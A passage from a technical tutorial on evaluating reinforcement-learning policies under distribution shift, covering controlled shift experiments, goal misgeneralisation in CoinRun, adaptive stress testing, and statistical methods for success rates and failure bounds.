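A hand-written controller, like the planner that Knott and colleagues ran on their unit tests, requires the fewest resources. But it often receives information that the policy lacks, as ORCA did in the crowd tests.

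| Check | What success proves | What failure proves |
|---|---|---|
| Route planner | A collision-free route exists | No route exists at the planner's resolution |
| Reference policy | The same sensors and network are enough | Little, since its training may have failed |
| Hand-written controller | The task is possible with the controller's inputs | Little, since the controller may be poor |

### One change at a time

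If a robot fails in a room with more obstacles, dimmer light and a new floor, nobody can tell which change mattered. The experimenter should therefore start by changing one parameter and pairing each shifted episode with an unshifted one that is otherwise set up identically, including the starting positions and the random numbers that the simulator and the policy draw.

Changing one configuration parameter can change several properties of the environment. Adding cylinders to a room of fixed size also narrows the gaps between them, and adding enemies changes the balance of a battle as well as its scale. To find out whether the narrower gaps or the number of cylinders causes the failures, the experimenter can add cylinders and enlarge the room in proportion.

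Combinations come afterwards, because two changes that do little harm separately may do a lot together. Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of ordinary episodes, 85% with more obstacles and 76% with a shorter-range sensor. If the two changes caused failures independently, the success rate with both would be

0.95 × (0.85 / 0.95) × (0.76 / 0.95) = 0.68

A measured rate of 40% would mean that the changes worsen each other's effects, perhaps because the robot now sees each obstacle too late to choose between gaps. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this.

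Two simultaneous changes can also cancel out in the observations. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the correct side. After the shift, it starts on the left only 30% of the time and the camera image is mirrored, so the camera still shows "left" at the start of 70% of episodes. An experimenter who also logs the true state will notice both changes.

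### Testing several strengths of the same change

Testing a policy at only one strength of shift can make it look unaffected or hopeless, depending on the strength chosen. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind ZSC-Eval, therefore tested a simulated household robot under four different changes, each at three strengths. The policy, GR00T N1.5, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement, but the same test design would also suit a reinforcement-learning policy.

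Wang and colleagues first made sure that the policy could do the tasks under normal conditions. From 16 candidate tasks, they kept the four that the policy completed in at least 12 of 20 attempts, including stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing lettuce. They did not test two other policies further because these had only 1 and 2 successes in 40 attempts, so their scores could hardly fall.

The changes were blurred images, a displaced robot base, a rotated external camera and dimmer lighting. Each figure below averages the four tasks, with 20 episodes per task. Without any change, the success rate was 73.8%.

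| Success (%) | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (standard deviation 1, 2, 4) | 55.0 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| Base position (2, 5, 10 cm and 2°, 5°, 10°) | 66.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 |
| Camera angle (up to 2°, 6°, 10°) | 73.8 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| Lighting (80%, 60%, 40% of normal) | 72.5 | 76.2 | 71.3 |

(The base values are standard deviations of random displacements and rotations.)

Each increase in blur lowers the success rate further. A single test with strong blur would have shown only that the policy can fail completely, while one with a 2° camera rotation would have suggested that camera angle doesn't matter. The apparent recovery between 6° and 10° of rotation comes from only 4 more successes in 80 episodes, so it may be chance.

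The complete failure under strong blur doesn't prove brittleness, because nobody showed that the tasks were still possible. Wang and colleagues checked 156 starting scenes for valid images and positions. This rules out a broken simulator, but the images may still have been too blurred for any policy to use. A reference policy trained on equally blurred images would help to settle whether the tasks were possible.

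The strengths of different changes are not comparable either. Medium blur lowers performance by 51 points and medium dimming doesn't lower it at all, but there is no common scale for comparing a blur of 2 with a 40% loss of light. The results show how much blur or dimming this policy tolerates, but they can't establish whether it is more sensitive to blur in general.

Dimmer lighting barely changes the average, but the results of individual tasks move in both directions. The paired episodes show how this happens. The drop in the success rate is

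drop = (successes that became failures − failures that became successes) / number of pairs

With medium dimming, 5 successes became failures and 7 failures became successes, so 12 of the 80 outcomes changed while the average rose by 2.5 points. With the mildest camera rotation, 4 outcomes changed in each direction and the average stayed the same.

These reversals may be due to chance rather than hidden sensitivity to light or camera angle. A slightly different first image can lead to a slightly different grasp, which changes the rest of the episode. If every attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 73.8%, two unrelated runs would have different outcomes in 2 × 0.738 × 0.262 = 39% of pairs, or about 31 of 80. Real episodes differ in difficulty, which lowers that figure, but chance could still explain 8 or 12 reversals. Counting how many outcomes change after a placebo, such as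 dimming the light by 0.1%, would help to settle this.

Wang and colleagues also divided each task into milestones, such as turning on the tap and then rinsing the lettuce. Strong blur turned 59 successes into failures, and in all 59 the robot failed before the first milestone. Such early failures were less common under milder changes. Medium camera rotation and mild blur each lowered the success rate by 18.8 points, with early failures in 4 of 21 cases and 8 of 22 cases, respectively.

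### When several properties change together

Some tests use a series of increasingly unfamiliar maps instead of varying a single parameter. Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, trained policies to steer a simulated four-legged robot through five hand-made maps with round obstacles. In their method, also called SAFTER, a filter checks each command before the robot carries it out. If the robot could no longer brake to a stop without hitting something, the filter changes the command as little as possible. The filter runs during both training and testing.

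The frozen policies were then tested on three new maps. The Low-Shift map has more obstacles than the training maps, still in rows, and swaps the start and goal areas. The Medium-Shift map has a similar number of obstacles but narrower passages between the rows. The High-Shift map has obstacles of different sizes, one of them square, and even narrower gaps.

| Success (%) | Training maps | Low | Medium | High |
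|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 99.7 | 98.8 | 88.6 | 61.4 |
| Same braking check, different solver | not reported | 99.4 | 75.0 | 67.4 |
| SEA-Nav | 91.2 | 93.8 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| CBF-CF (checks current safety only) | 90.1 | 69.0 | 48.4 | 33.8 |
| CBF-RL | 84.8 | 61.2 | 46.2 | 31.0 |
| No filter | not reported | 34.2 | 20.8 | 17.4 |

SEA-Nav, an earlier method for the same kind of robot, never succeeds on the High-Shift map. Other policies can cross the map, and the best of them, a variant of SAFTER, succeeds 76.2% of the time without having trained on it. So at least 76.2 percentage points of SEA-Nav's drop in success rate are due to brittleness, provided that both robots have the same sensors and speed limits.

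The cause of SEA-Nav's failure is less clear. The sizes, shapes and spacing of the obstacles all change between the Medium-Shift and High-Shift maps. Speed may also matter, because a faster robot has less time to react in a tight gap. On the Low-Shift map, SEA-Nav's successful runs average 0.84 m/s (11.57 m in 13.70 seconds) and SAFTER's average 0.42 m/s. Separating these explanations would require one map with the new shapes and the old spacing, another with the old shapes and the new spacing, and a speed limit on SEA-Nav.

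The first rung has the same problem. CBF-RL loses 23.6 points there, either because of the extra obstacles or because start and goal have changed places. Each rung is also a single layout, so one awkward corner could account for much of a result. A ladder like this can show that unfamiliar maps cause failures, but varying one parameter over many random layouts is better for finding out why.

Testing several levels of shift was still worthwhile, because the best design depends on the level. Cinun and Hu normally use a reward term that discourages the policy from relying on the filter. Removing that term lowers success on the Low-Shift map from 98.8% to 95.6%, which on its own would be a reason to keep it. But removing it raises success from 88.6% to 94.4% on the Medium-Shift map and from 61.4% to 76.2% on the High-Shift map.

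### Separating things that coincided in training

Finding out what a policy has learned to pursue requires a shift that separates two things that always occurred together in training. Adding obstacles or blur can only show how much change the policy tolerates. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the standard example, a simple platform game called CoinRun. The character starts at the far left of a level, has to get past deadly obstacles, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. With enough training levels, agents learn to play almost perfectly on all of them.

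In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels with the coin always at the end. The training score couldn't distinguish an agent that had learned to collect coins from one that had learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

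Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a loss of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Both give a low return, so the experimenter has to record what happened in each episode as well as the score. The remedies may differ. An agent that falls into pits needs more practice at jumping, while an agent that runs past the coin needs levels where running right isn't rewarded.

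An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes collect it by accident, so the test also needs a baseline. Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. In a similar experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, 3.63 points above the baseline of 55.50%. That difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

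Agents that seemed to have learned to run to the right might instead have been heading for the wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues separated these two goals by making the wall passable. In all 114 episodes in which an agent reached the wall, it continued through it. However, the value network used to train the policy gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, so the two networks had learned different proxies for the coin.

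They also give a more formal test of whether a failing policy is pursuing a goal. It compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent took:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)  and  p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The goal-seeker explanation averages over possible goals R, and the device explanation averages over rules d that pursue no goal, with η as the prior weight of each. In a small gridworld, one policy kept going to the goal's old position. Its path had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the goal-seeker explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the path was about e^15.9, or 8 million, times more likely under the first. For a policy that got stuck in unfamiliar cells, the probability of being a goal-seeker was 7%. Langosco and colleagues admit that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where counting outcomes is the realistic choice.

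Changing the number of objects can also expose a learned goal. In another of their games, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the test had twice as many keys as chests, agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys, though half of them were useless.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

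*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines when training can leave the wrong goal in place. It calls a level "distinguishing" if a policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal can fall more than a set amount C short of the best possible return. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If one training level in a thousand is distinguishing, that loss is at most 0.001, and training may never correct it. If every level is distinguishing after the shift, the policy can lose more than C on average.

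This proves only that the failure is possible, and the CoinRun agents did much better with α at just 0.02. The definition also helps in designing tests. An agent that runs to the right will still collect a coin moved two steps back from the end of the level, so the experimenter should choose test levels where pursuing the wrong goal lowers the agent's reward.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also examined a remedy in which a second program searches for such levels automatically. It picks training levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return. (Regret equals brittleness when the reference policy is perfect.) In theory, a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum cannot lose much return by pursuing the wrong goal in any level that the program can generate. In gridworld experiments, policies trained with current versions of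 this method pursued the wrong goal less often than policies trained on random levels, but still did so in some cases. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels.

Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 training histories in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent learned to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, and some then trained on a second object. The researchers then tested the agents in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tried all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

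The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score_A − score_B))

Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. But an agent in the earlier study favoured colour: after training to reach a yellow line, it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. An experimenter therefore has to test which feature a network will follow.

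Policies often kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second, even when the second goal shared no features with the first. If a policy was pretrained on another task, its designers should therefore also test whether it still pursues the earlier goal.

### Sampled, hand-written and searched cases

An experimenter can draw test episodes at random, write them by hand or search for ones that make the policy fail. Random episodes give a failure rate for the distribution they come from but can easily miss rare problems. If one episode in a thousand ends in a crash, there is a 90% chance that 100 random episodes will include no crash. Hand-written cases, like the Overcooked unit tests, can include rare situations, and a search can find failures that nobody thought to write a test for.

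Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. A second program learns to control the surroundings of the system under test, such as how a pedestrian walks or how much noise a sensor has, while the system itself stays unchanged. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains, the simulator returns the likelihood of each disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. The second program gets a higher reward for likely disturbances and for reaching a failure, and the method doesn't require access to the tested system's inner workings. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) applied the method to a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions.

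*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t ∈ E

Here s₀ to s_t are the successive states, a₀ to a_t are the disturbances, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. Suppose a crash requires a pedestrian to move sideways by a total of 4 standard deviations of the usual step-to-step variation. Under a normal distribution, one jump of that size has a relative likelihood of e^−8, while four steps of 1 standard deviation each have a combined relative likelihood of e^−2. The gradual drift is about 400 times more likely, so the search ranks it higher.

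A search can find a crash on every attempt even if the policy rarely crashes. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing paths, and the search returns only the likeliest one it has found. If that path has a probability of one in a million, the failure rate could be one in a million, or one in a hundred if there are ten thousand equally likely failing paths. To estimate the rate, the experimenter has to sample episodes from a realistic distribution.

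The result also depends on the simulator and the definition of failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) suggests as future work more realistic pedestrians and sensors and a stricter definition of failure. If every contact counts as a failure, a search may return a case in which a pedestrian walks into a parked car, which no driving policy could prevent.

Lee's differential version avoids much of this problem by searching for disturbances that make one system fail but not another. If the second system is a reference policy, every case it finds is solvable but the tested policy fails it, which makes this the most direct way to search for brittleness.

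In games, the second program can be an opponent. In the best-known example, researchers in 2022 trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The adversary won nearly all its games by luring KataGo into blunders. Human amateurs, who are far weaker than KataGo, could beat the adversary, so the test passes the solvability check. But the adversary's win rate doesn't estimate how often KataGo would blunder against ordinary opponents, who don't look for the positions that cause these blunders.

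### Keeping test settings out of tuning

If developers choose a policy by its score on the shifted settings, those settings are no longer a fair test. Suppose five versions of a policy are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. The highest of the five scores will be about 3.5 points too high on average. The researchers who tuned the laser filter in the cylinder-room study could have avoided this by keeping a second set of shifted rooms for the final test.

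Wang and colleagues took more care. They fixed the list of candidate tasks, the required success rate and the milestone definitions before seeing any shifted results, and chose the strengths of blur and lighting without running the policy. Their baseline may still be biased, because the screening runs and the reported normal-condition runs both contain 59 successes in 80 episodes and so may be the same runs. If they are, choosing tasks for their high scores and then reusing those scores would make the baseline a little too high and every drop a little too large. Measuring the baseline on new episodes would avoid this bias.

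The experimenter should also write down beforehand what counts as a failure. On SAFTER's High-Shift map, CBF-CF succeeds more often than CBF-RL (33.8% against 31.0%), but it crashes, falls or hits the boundary wall more often too (66.2% against 53.6%). Both are possible because CBF-RL more often runs out of time. An experimenter who chose the measure after seeing the results could therefore make either method look better.

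### A test plan for one navigation policy

Suppose a wheeled robot has learned to cross a 15 m by 15 m room and stop on a green mat. The robot has a radius of 0.3 m, a top speed of 1 m/s, a camera, and a laser scanner with a range of 5 m. It has 60 seconds to reach the mat. Training rooms contained 9 to 18 cylinders, each also with a radius of 0.3 m. The robot always started at the south wall, and the mat was always against the north wall.

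The developers may tune the policy on separate rooms with up to 22 cylinders. They then freeze it, and nobody runs it on the settings below until the plan is written down. A success means stopping on the mat in time without touching anything. Crashes, timeouts and arrivals at the north wall when the mat is not there are recorded separately. The policy counts as brittle at a setting if it trails the best reference policy by more than 10 points.

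| Step | Setting | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Fresh rooms with 9 to 18 cylinders | Stop if success is below 90% |
| Density | 14, 18, 27, 36 and 45 cylinders | Planner on every room; reference policies for 36 cylinders and for the full range; hand-written controller |
| Sensor | 14 cylinders; scanner range of 5, 4, 3 and 2 m | Same rooms; reference policy trained at 3 m |
| Combination | 36 cylinders and a range of 3 m | Rate predicted from the two separate changes; reference policy trained on both |
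| Goal | 14 cylinders; mat 5 to 10 m from the north wall | How often the robot crosses the same spot when the mat is at the wall |
| Search | 18 cylinders; a program chooses their positions and the sensor noise | Keep only crashes that a reference policy avoids |

For the density sweep, the experimenter starts with randomly generated rooms of 14 cylinders and adds more without moving the existing ones, so each room has a version at every density. If the planner finds no route shorter than 30 m at the highest density, the experimenter drops that room at all densities. This should be rare, because 45 cylinders, enlarged by the robot's radius, block only about a fifth of the floor.

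In a placebo run at 14 cylinders, the experimenter adds sensor noise too small to matter, to measure how many outcomes change by chance. The experimenter reports the crashes found by the search individually, with the random seeds needed to replay them, rather than as a percentage. In the goal test, a robot that drives past the mat and stops at the north wall has kept its driving skill but learned the wrong goal.

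Suppose the policy succeeds in 62% of rooms with 36 cylinders. If the reference policy for that density reaches 88%, the 26-point gap measures the policy's brittleness, and training in denser rooms is the obvious remedy. If the reference policy reaches only 64% while a hand-written controller with the same sensors reaches 91%, the rooms are manageable but the training method is not good enough, so adding dense rooms to the training would probably help little. If the reference policy and the controller both reach about 60%, the planner's routes prove only that a path exists, and the experimenter can't yet tell whether a robot with these sensors could find it in time.

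## How should the results be scored, and how certain are they?

A density sweep gives one success rate per density, and the experimenter usually wants to reduce these to a single number. Suppose two policies, A and B, learned to cross rooms with about 14 cylinders, and the experimenter tests both at that density and at four higher ones. The last row gives the success rate of the best reference policy at each density. The figures are invented and, for now, free of measurement error.

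| Success (%) with | 14 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 45 cylinders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 96 | 94 | 88 | 72 | 34 |
| Policy B | 70 | 52 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| Reference policy | 96 | 95 | 92 | 85 | 60 |

Which policy comes out ahead depends on the summary:

| Summary | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between 14 cylinders and the average of the denser settings | 24 points | 20 points | B |
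| Share of the 14-cylinder score retained in the denser settings | 75% | 71% | A |
| Share of the reference policy's score, averaged over the denser settings | 84% | 62% | A |
| Average over all five settings, equal weights | 76.8 | 54.0 | A |
| Average with 80% of the weight on 45 cylinders | 44.7 | 49.5 | B |
| Worst setting | 34 | 48 | B |
| Average of the two worst settings | 53 | 49 | A |

B has the smaller gap because its score was already low with 14 cylinders, 26 points below the reference policy's. In the denser rooms it trails the reference policy by 33 points on average, compared with 11 for A. B would have failed the competence check in the test plan and been excluded before the sweep began.

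The share retained accounts for different starting levels, but it needs a score with a meaningful zero, such as a success rate, and returns often lack one. A policy whose return falls from 95 to 60 retains 63%. If the designer adds a bonus of 100 points to every episode, the same behaviour produces returns of 195 and 160, and the share retained becomes 82%.

Wibowo and colleagues calculated relative losses from the published results of RL-ViGen, a benchmark that mostly changes what trained agents see. In its driving simulator's hardest weather, the methods DrQ and SRM lost about 40% and 51% of their training returns. SRM's return was still higher, at 45 compared with DrQ's 23, because its training return had been about 92 and DrQ's about 38 (both estimated from published graphs). On new road layouts, two other methods lost more than 100% because their returns were slightly negative.

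Dividing each policy's score by the reference policy's score, as ZSC-Eval does with its best responses, can't change the ranking of two policies at a single setting. When scores are combined across several settings, it gives more weight to those where the reference policy scores low. A shortfall of 6 points is 10% of the reference score when that score is 60, and about 6% when it is 95.

The weights in a weighted average should reflect how often each density will occur or how much it matters. The quadruped study put two thirds of the weight on the three densest settings. In the invented example, if the other settings share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A only if rooms with 45 cylinders get more than about 70% of the total. The weights belong in the written test plan, along with the definition of a failure.

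Leaving a setting out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reanalysed the original results from 14 SMAC battles. Across all 14, the algorithm QMIX outperformed VDN. Across a plausible selection of six (two easy, two medium and two hard), the two algorithms performed equally well and VDN learned faster.

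### Averaging over the worst levels

Five densities are too few for a stable "worst share", but a generator can supply thousands of levels. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) used this approach with JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot navigates by laser. They considered hand-designed test levels arbitrary and wanted to know how policies perform on the levels they handle worst.

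One way to score a policy is to sample 10,000 random solvable levels and run the policy for 10 episodes on each. The policy is then run again on the α% of levels with the lowest success rates. The score is the average success rate over the new episodes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of success.

Without the second run, the estimated success rate on the worst 1% of levels would be too low. Suppose a policy has a 90% chance of success on every level. With 10 episodes per level, it will succeed 6 times or fewer on about 128 of the 10,000 levels by chance. The worst 1% would then appear to have a success rate of about 58%, but the policy would succeed about 90% of the time in new episodes on the same levels.

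Rutherford and colleagues report that their own training method did best on this measure. It trains on levels the agent solves only sometimes, ranking each level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on it. The product is largest at p = 0.5 and zero for levels the agent always or never solves.

Each policy has its own worst levels, so two CVaR scores usually describe different sets of rooms. This study also drew its test levels at random rather than deliberately shifting them. In a shift test, the experimenter could sample 10,000 rooms with 36 cylinders and compare the tested policy's CVaR with the reference policy's success on those same worst rooms.

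### Success, harm and inaction

All these summaries inherit the faults of the score they combine. The grid robot's mean return of 60, for example, concealed a crash in every fourth run. With the same rewards (100 points for arriving, −1 per step and −10 for a collision) and a time limit of 40 steps, two very different policies would share that average:

| Behaviour | Average return |
|---|---|
| Always arrives, but takes all 40 steps | 60 |
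| Arrives in 15 steps in 75% of episodes, crashes on step 5 in 25% | 0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × (−15) = 60 |
| Arrives in 15 steps in 80% of episodes, stands still until time runs out in 20% | 0.80 × 85 + 0.20 × (−40) = 60 |

Crashing on step 5 gives a higher return than standing still, because the crash ends the episode and stops the step penalties. If a shift turned some of the third policy's timeouts into early crashes, that policy's average return would rise.

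Experimenters should therefore report at least three rates: how often the robot completes the task, how often it does harm, and how often it stops or runs out of time. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) also use a combined measure, which counts an episode as a failure if the robot doesn't complete the task or if its total safety cost exceeds a set budget. One policy for a simulated walking robot failed the task in only 1.5% of episodes but broke the safety limit in 99.8%, so it would have passed a test of task performance alone.

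Separate rates for task failure and safety violations are still necessary. In a simulated car task, a policy trained with PPO always completed the task under normal conditions but broke the safety limit in 19.5% of episodes. When the researchers added noise to its sensor readings, at a setting of 5% of each reading's range, it broke the limit in 14.6% of episodes and failed the task in 70.1%. Judged by safety violations alone, the policy did better with noise, probably because the car got less done.

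### How certain is a success rate?

If a policy succeeds in 90 of 100 independent episodes, its true success rate could easily be 85% or 94%. The 95% exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval runs from 82.4% to 95.1%. Its lower end is the success rate at which 90 or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which 90 or fewer would.

A run without any failures leaves uncertainty too. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 100 episodes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

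p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295

so a policy that fails 3% of the time has almost a 5% chance of passing 100 episodes without a failure. To bring the limit down to 1%, the experimenter needs about 300 episodes without a failure, and for 0.1% about 3,000. The usual shortcut for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is useless here. With no observed failures it gives zero, as if the experimenter had proved that the policy never fails.

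For k failures in N episodes, the general upper limit is

p_max = the (1 − δ) quantile of a Beta(k + 1, N − k) distribution

where δ is the accepted chance that the true failure rate lies above the limit. Standard statistics software calculates it directly. The formula assumes independent episodes, so 100 episodes on the same 10 maps give less information about new maps than 100 episodes on 100 maps.

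Brittleness is a difference between two measured rates and so has more uncertainty than either. In the test plan, the reference policy reached 88% with 36 cylinders and the tested policy 62%. With 100 separate episodes for each, the standard error of the 26-point difference is

√(0.88 × 0.12/100 + 0.62 × 0.38/100) = 0.058

or about 6 points, which puts the brittleness roughly between 15 and 37 points. That is enough to call the policy brittle under the plan's 10-point rule, but it leaves a wide range for the size of the problem. Running both policies in the same rooms usually narrows it, because some rooms are hard for both.

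### Ten thousand episodes and nine settings

GS and colleagues use the exact upper limit on a policy's failure rate to decide whether a buyer should accept the policy when its supplier won't reveal how it works. They run 10,000 episodes at each setting and accept the policy there only if the limit is at most 5%. In one car experiment, they use all nine combinations of mass and friction at 75%, 100% and 125% of normal.

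Testing nine settings raises the chance of at least one error. If each limit had a 10% chance of being too low and the errors were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.9⁹ = 61%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 10% by nine, so that each limit has a 1.1% chance of error and the chance of any error is at most 10%. This makes the test stricter. In the reported results, a policy passes only if it fails in no more than about 4.5% of the 10,000 episodes.

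The PPO car policy failed in 19.9% of episodes at normal mass and friction, and in 18.2% to 21.6% at the other eight settings. Almost every failure was a safety violation. The policy was therefore unacceptable before mass or friction changed, and fixing its response to those changes would have left most of the failures. The shift had a small effect, with failure rates of 21% to 22% at high friction and 18% to 19% at low friction. This difference is large relative to the standard error of each rate, 0.4 points.

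A pass or fail result is less informative than the failure rate. Another car policy, trained with a penalty for unsafe behaviour, failed in 4.60% of episodes under normal conditions. Its upper limit was 5.10%, so it narrowly missed passing. With noise added to its actions, it failed in 4.44% of episodes and passed, with an upper limit of 4.93%. The difference is 16 episodes in 10,000, which could easily be due to chance, so there is no reason to think the noise made the car safer.

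GS and colleagues also calculate a lower limit for the mean return, using Hoeffding's inequality:

true mean ≥ measured mean − (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible returns. For a PPO policy in a different task, the measured mean was 26.45 and the lower limit −273.54. Working backwards from these numbers, the assumed range b − a was 20,000 points. The limit is mathematically valid, but it is too loose to tell a buyer anything. A tighter range for the return would help far more than extra episodes, since halving the distance between the mean and the limit takes four times as many episodes.

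### From one policy to a training recipe

GS and colleagues trained each algorithm only once per task, so the car results describe one particular PPO policy. Testing a single policy is right for a buyer who will use that policy. A researcher who wants to know whether PPO produces reliable car policies has to train several with different seeds, because another seed could give a much better or worse policy.

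Suppose the success rates of policies from different seeds have a standard deviation σ_seed, and single episodes of one policy have a standard deviation σ_ep. With R training runs and N episodes for each, the standard error of the overall average is

√(σ_seed² / R + σ_ep² / (R · N))

Running more episodes shrinks only the second term. The table uses a σ_seed of 20 points and a σ_ep of 40 points. The σ_seed value is close to the spread between seeds in the crowd study when a seventeenth pedestrian appeared.

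| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 4.8 |

Running a hundred times as many episodes on the same five policies barely reduces the error, while spreading 500 episodes over 20 policies nearly halves it. However, training the 15 extra policies usually takes most of the compute.

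Gorsane and colleagues surveyed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning published from 2016 to 2022. About a third reported no measure of uncertainty, and there was no clear standard for the number of training runs. They proposed a protocol that builds on Agarwal and colleagues' 2021 recommendations for single-agent work. It uses 10 training runs, 32 test episodes at regular points during training, and 320 test episodes for the best policy from each run.

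The protocol combines the results using the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores and is also used in ZSC-Eval. It calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap, which randomly resamples the runs within each task, with replacement, keeping the number of runs the same, and then recalculates the interquartile mean. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting means as the interval.

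The interquartile mean can hide failed training runs, as well as partners with which a policy scores very badly. If eight of ten policies score 90% after the shift and two score 0%, the ordinary mean is 72% and the interquartile mean is 90%. Plotting every run's score takes little space and shows the failed runs.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still vary in how many seeds they use, from one for most scores in the cylinder-room study to ten in OvercookedV2. If a training recipe fails badly in 10% of runs, the chance of seeing no such failure is 0.9¹⁰ = 35% with ten runs and 0.9⁵ = 59% with five.

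### Policies that keep learning after the shift

If a policy keeps learning after the shift, a single score doesn't measure how far its performance fell or how quickly it recovered. Wibowo and colleagues propose a shift adaptation score (SAS) that combines several such quantities. It first rescales performance so that 0 is the worst possible and 1 is the best.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z_pre, Z_post | Average performance in a period before and a period after the shift |
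| Z_min, Z_end | Lowest performance after the shift, and performance at the end of that period |
| Δ_rec | The rebound, Z_end − Z_min |
| T_rec | Time taken to recover to a chosen target; 0 if no recovery was necessary |
| H_post | Length of the period after the shift; also the value of T_rec if the policy never recovers |

The formula is

SAS = √(Z_final · Z_end) / (1 + (T_rec / H_post) · (1 − Δ_rec) · (1 − Z_end))

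with Z_final = Z_post + [(1 − Z_post) / (2 − Z_post)] · (Z_pre − Z_post)

The numerator of the SAS combines average and final performance, and the denominator penalizes slow recovery. Suppose a learner averages 0.9 before the shift and 0.6 after it, drops as low as 0.3, ends at 0.8 and never reaches its target of 0.9. Then Z_final is 0.69, the numerator is 0.74, the denominator is 1.1 and the SAS is 0.67.

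The SAS is a poor measure of adaptation alone because Wibowo and colleagues chose to give credit for good performance before the shift. If the same learner had averaged only 0.5 before the shift, its SAS would be 0.61. A learner that improved from 0.5 to 0.6 would therefore score lower than one that fell from 0.9 to 0.6, even though both did equally well afterwards. A deeper fall can also raise the score. If the original learner had dropped to 0.1 instead of 0.3, with the same average and the same ending, its larger rebound would lift the SAS to 0.70.

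In one experiment, three algorithms learned to cross a 30-by-30 grid for 400 episodes, with one change after episode 250. When the obstacles began to move, DQN scored 0.84, A2C 0.45 and PPO 0.39. When the agent's view moved by one cell in each direction, the order reversed, with PPO at 0.73, A2C at 0.58 and DQN at 0.53. Each score is an average of five runs, and several of the differences between algorithms are small compared with the variation between runs.

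Wibowo and colleagues separately report the immediate effect of the shift, measured as the change from the last value before it to the first value after it. This comes closest to a zero-shot test, but their success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one new episode can change it by at most 0.02. DQN's immediate drop reached this maximum when the starting position changed, so all five runs must have failed their first episode after the change. To measure the zero-shot effect properly, the experimenter would freeze a copy of the policy at the moment of the shift and run it for many episodes.

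### Following performance over time

Frozen policies may also need their scores recorded over time, because conditions can change while they are in use. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of three agents in steadily worsening conditions. All three average 10 points, but one never declines and another starts highest and ends lowest.

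When the experimenter controls the timing of the shift, they recommend running the policy twice, with the shift halfway through one run and no shift in the other. The effect is a difference in differences:

effect = (shifted run after − shifted run before) − (control run after − control run before)

If both runs average 20 points per episode in the first half, and the shifted run then falls to 12 while the control rises to 21, the effect of the shift is −8 − 1 = −9 points per episode. In a deterministic simulator with fixed seeds, the first halves are identical, so the control shows exactly what would have happened without the shift. The total loss is the sum of the effect over the episodes.

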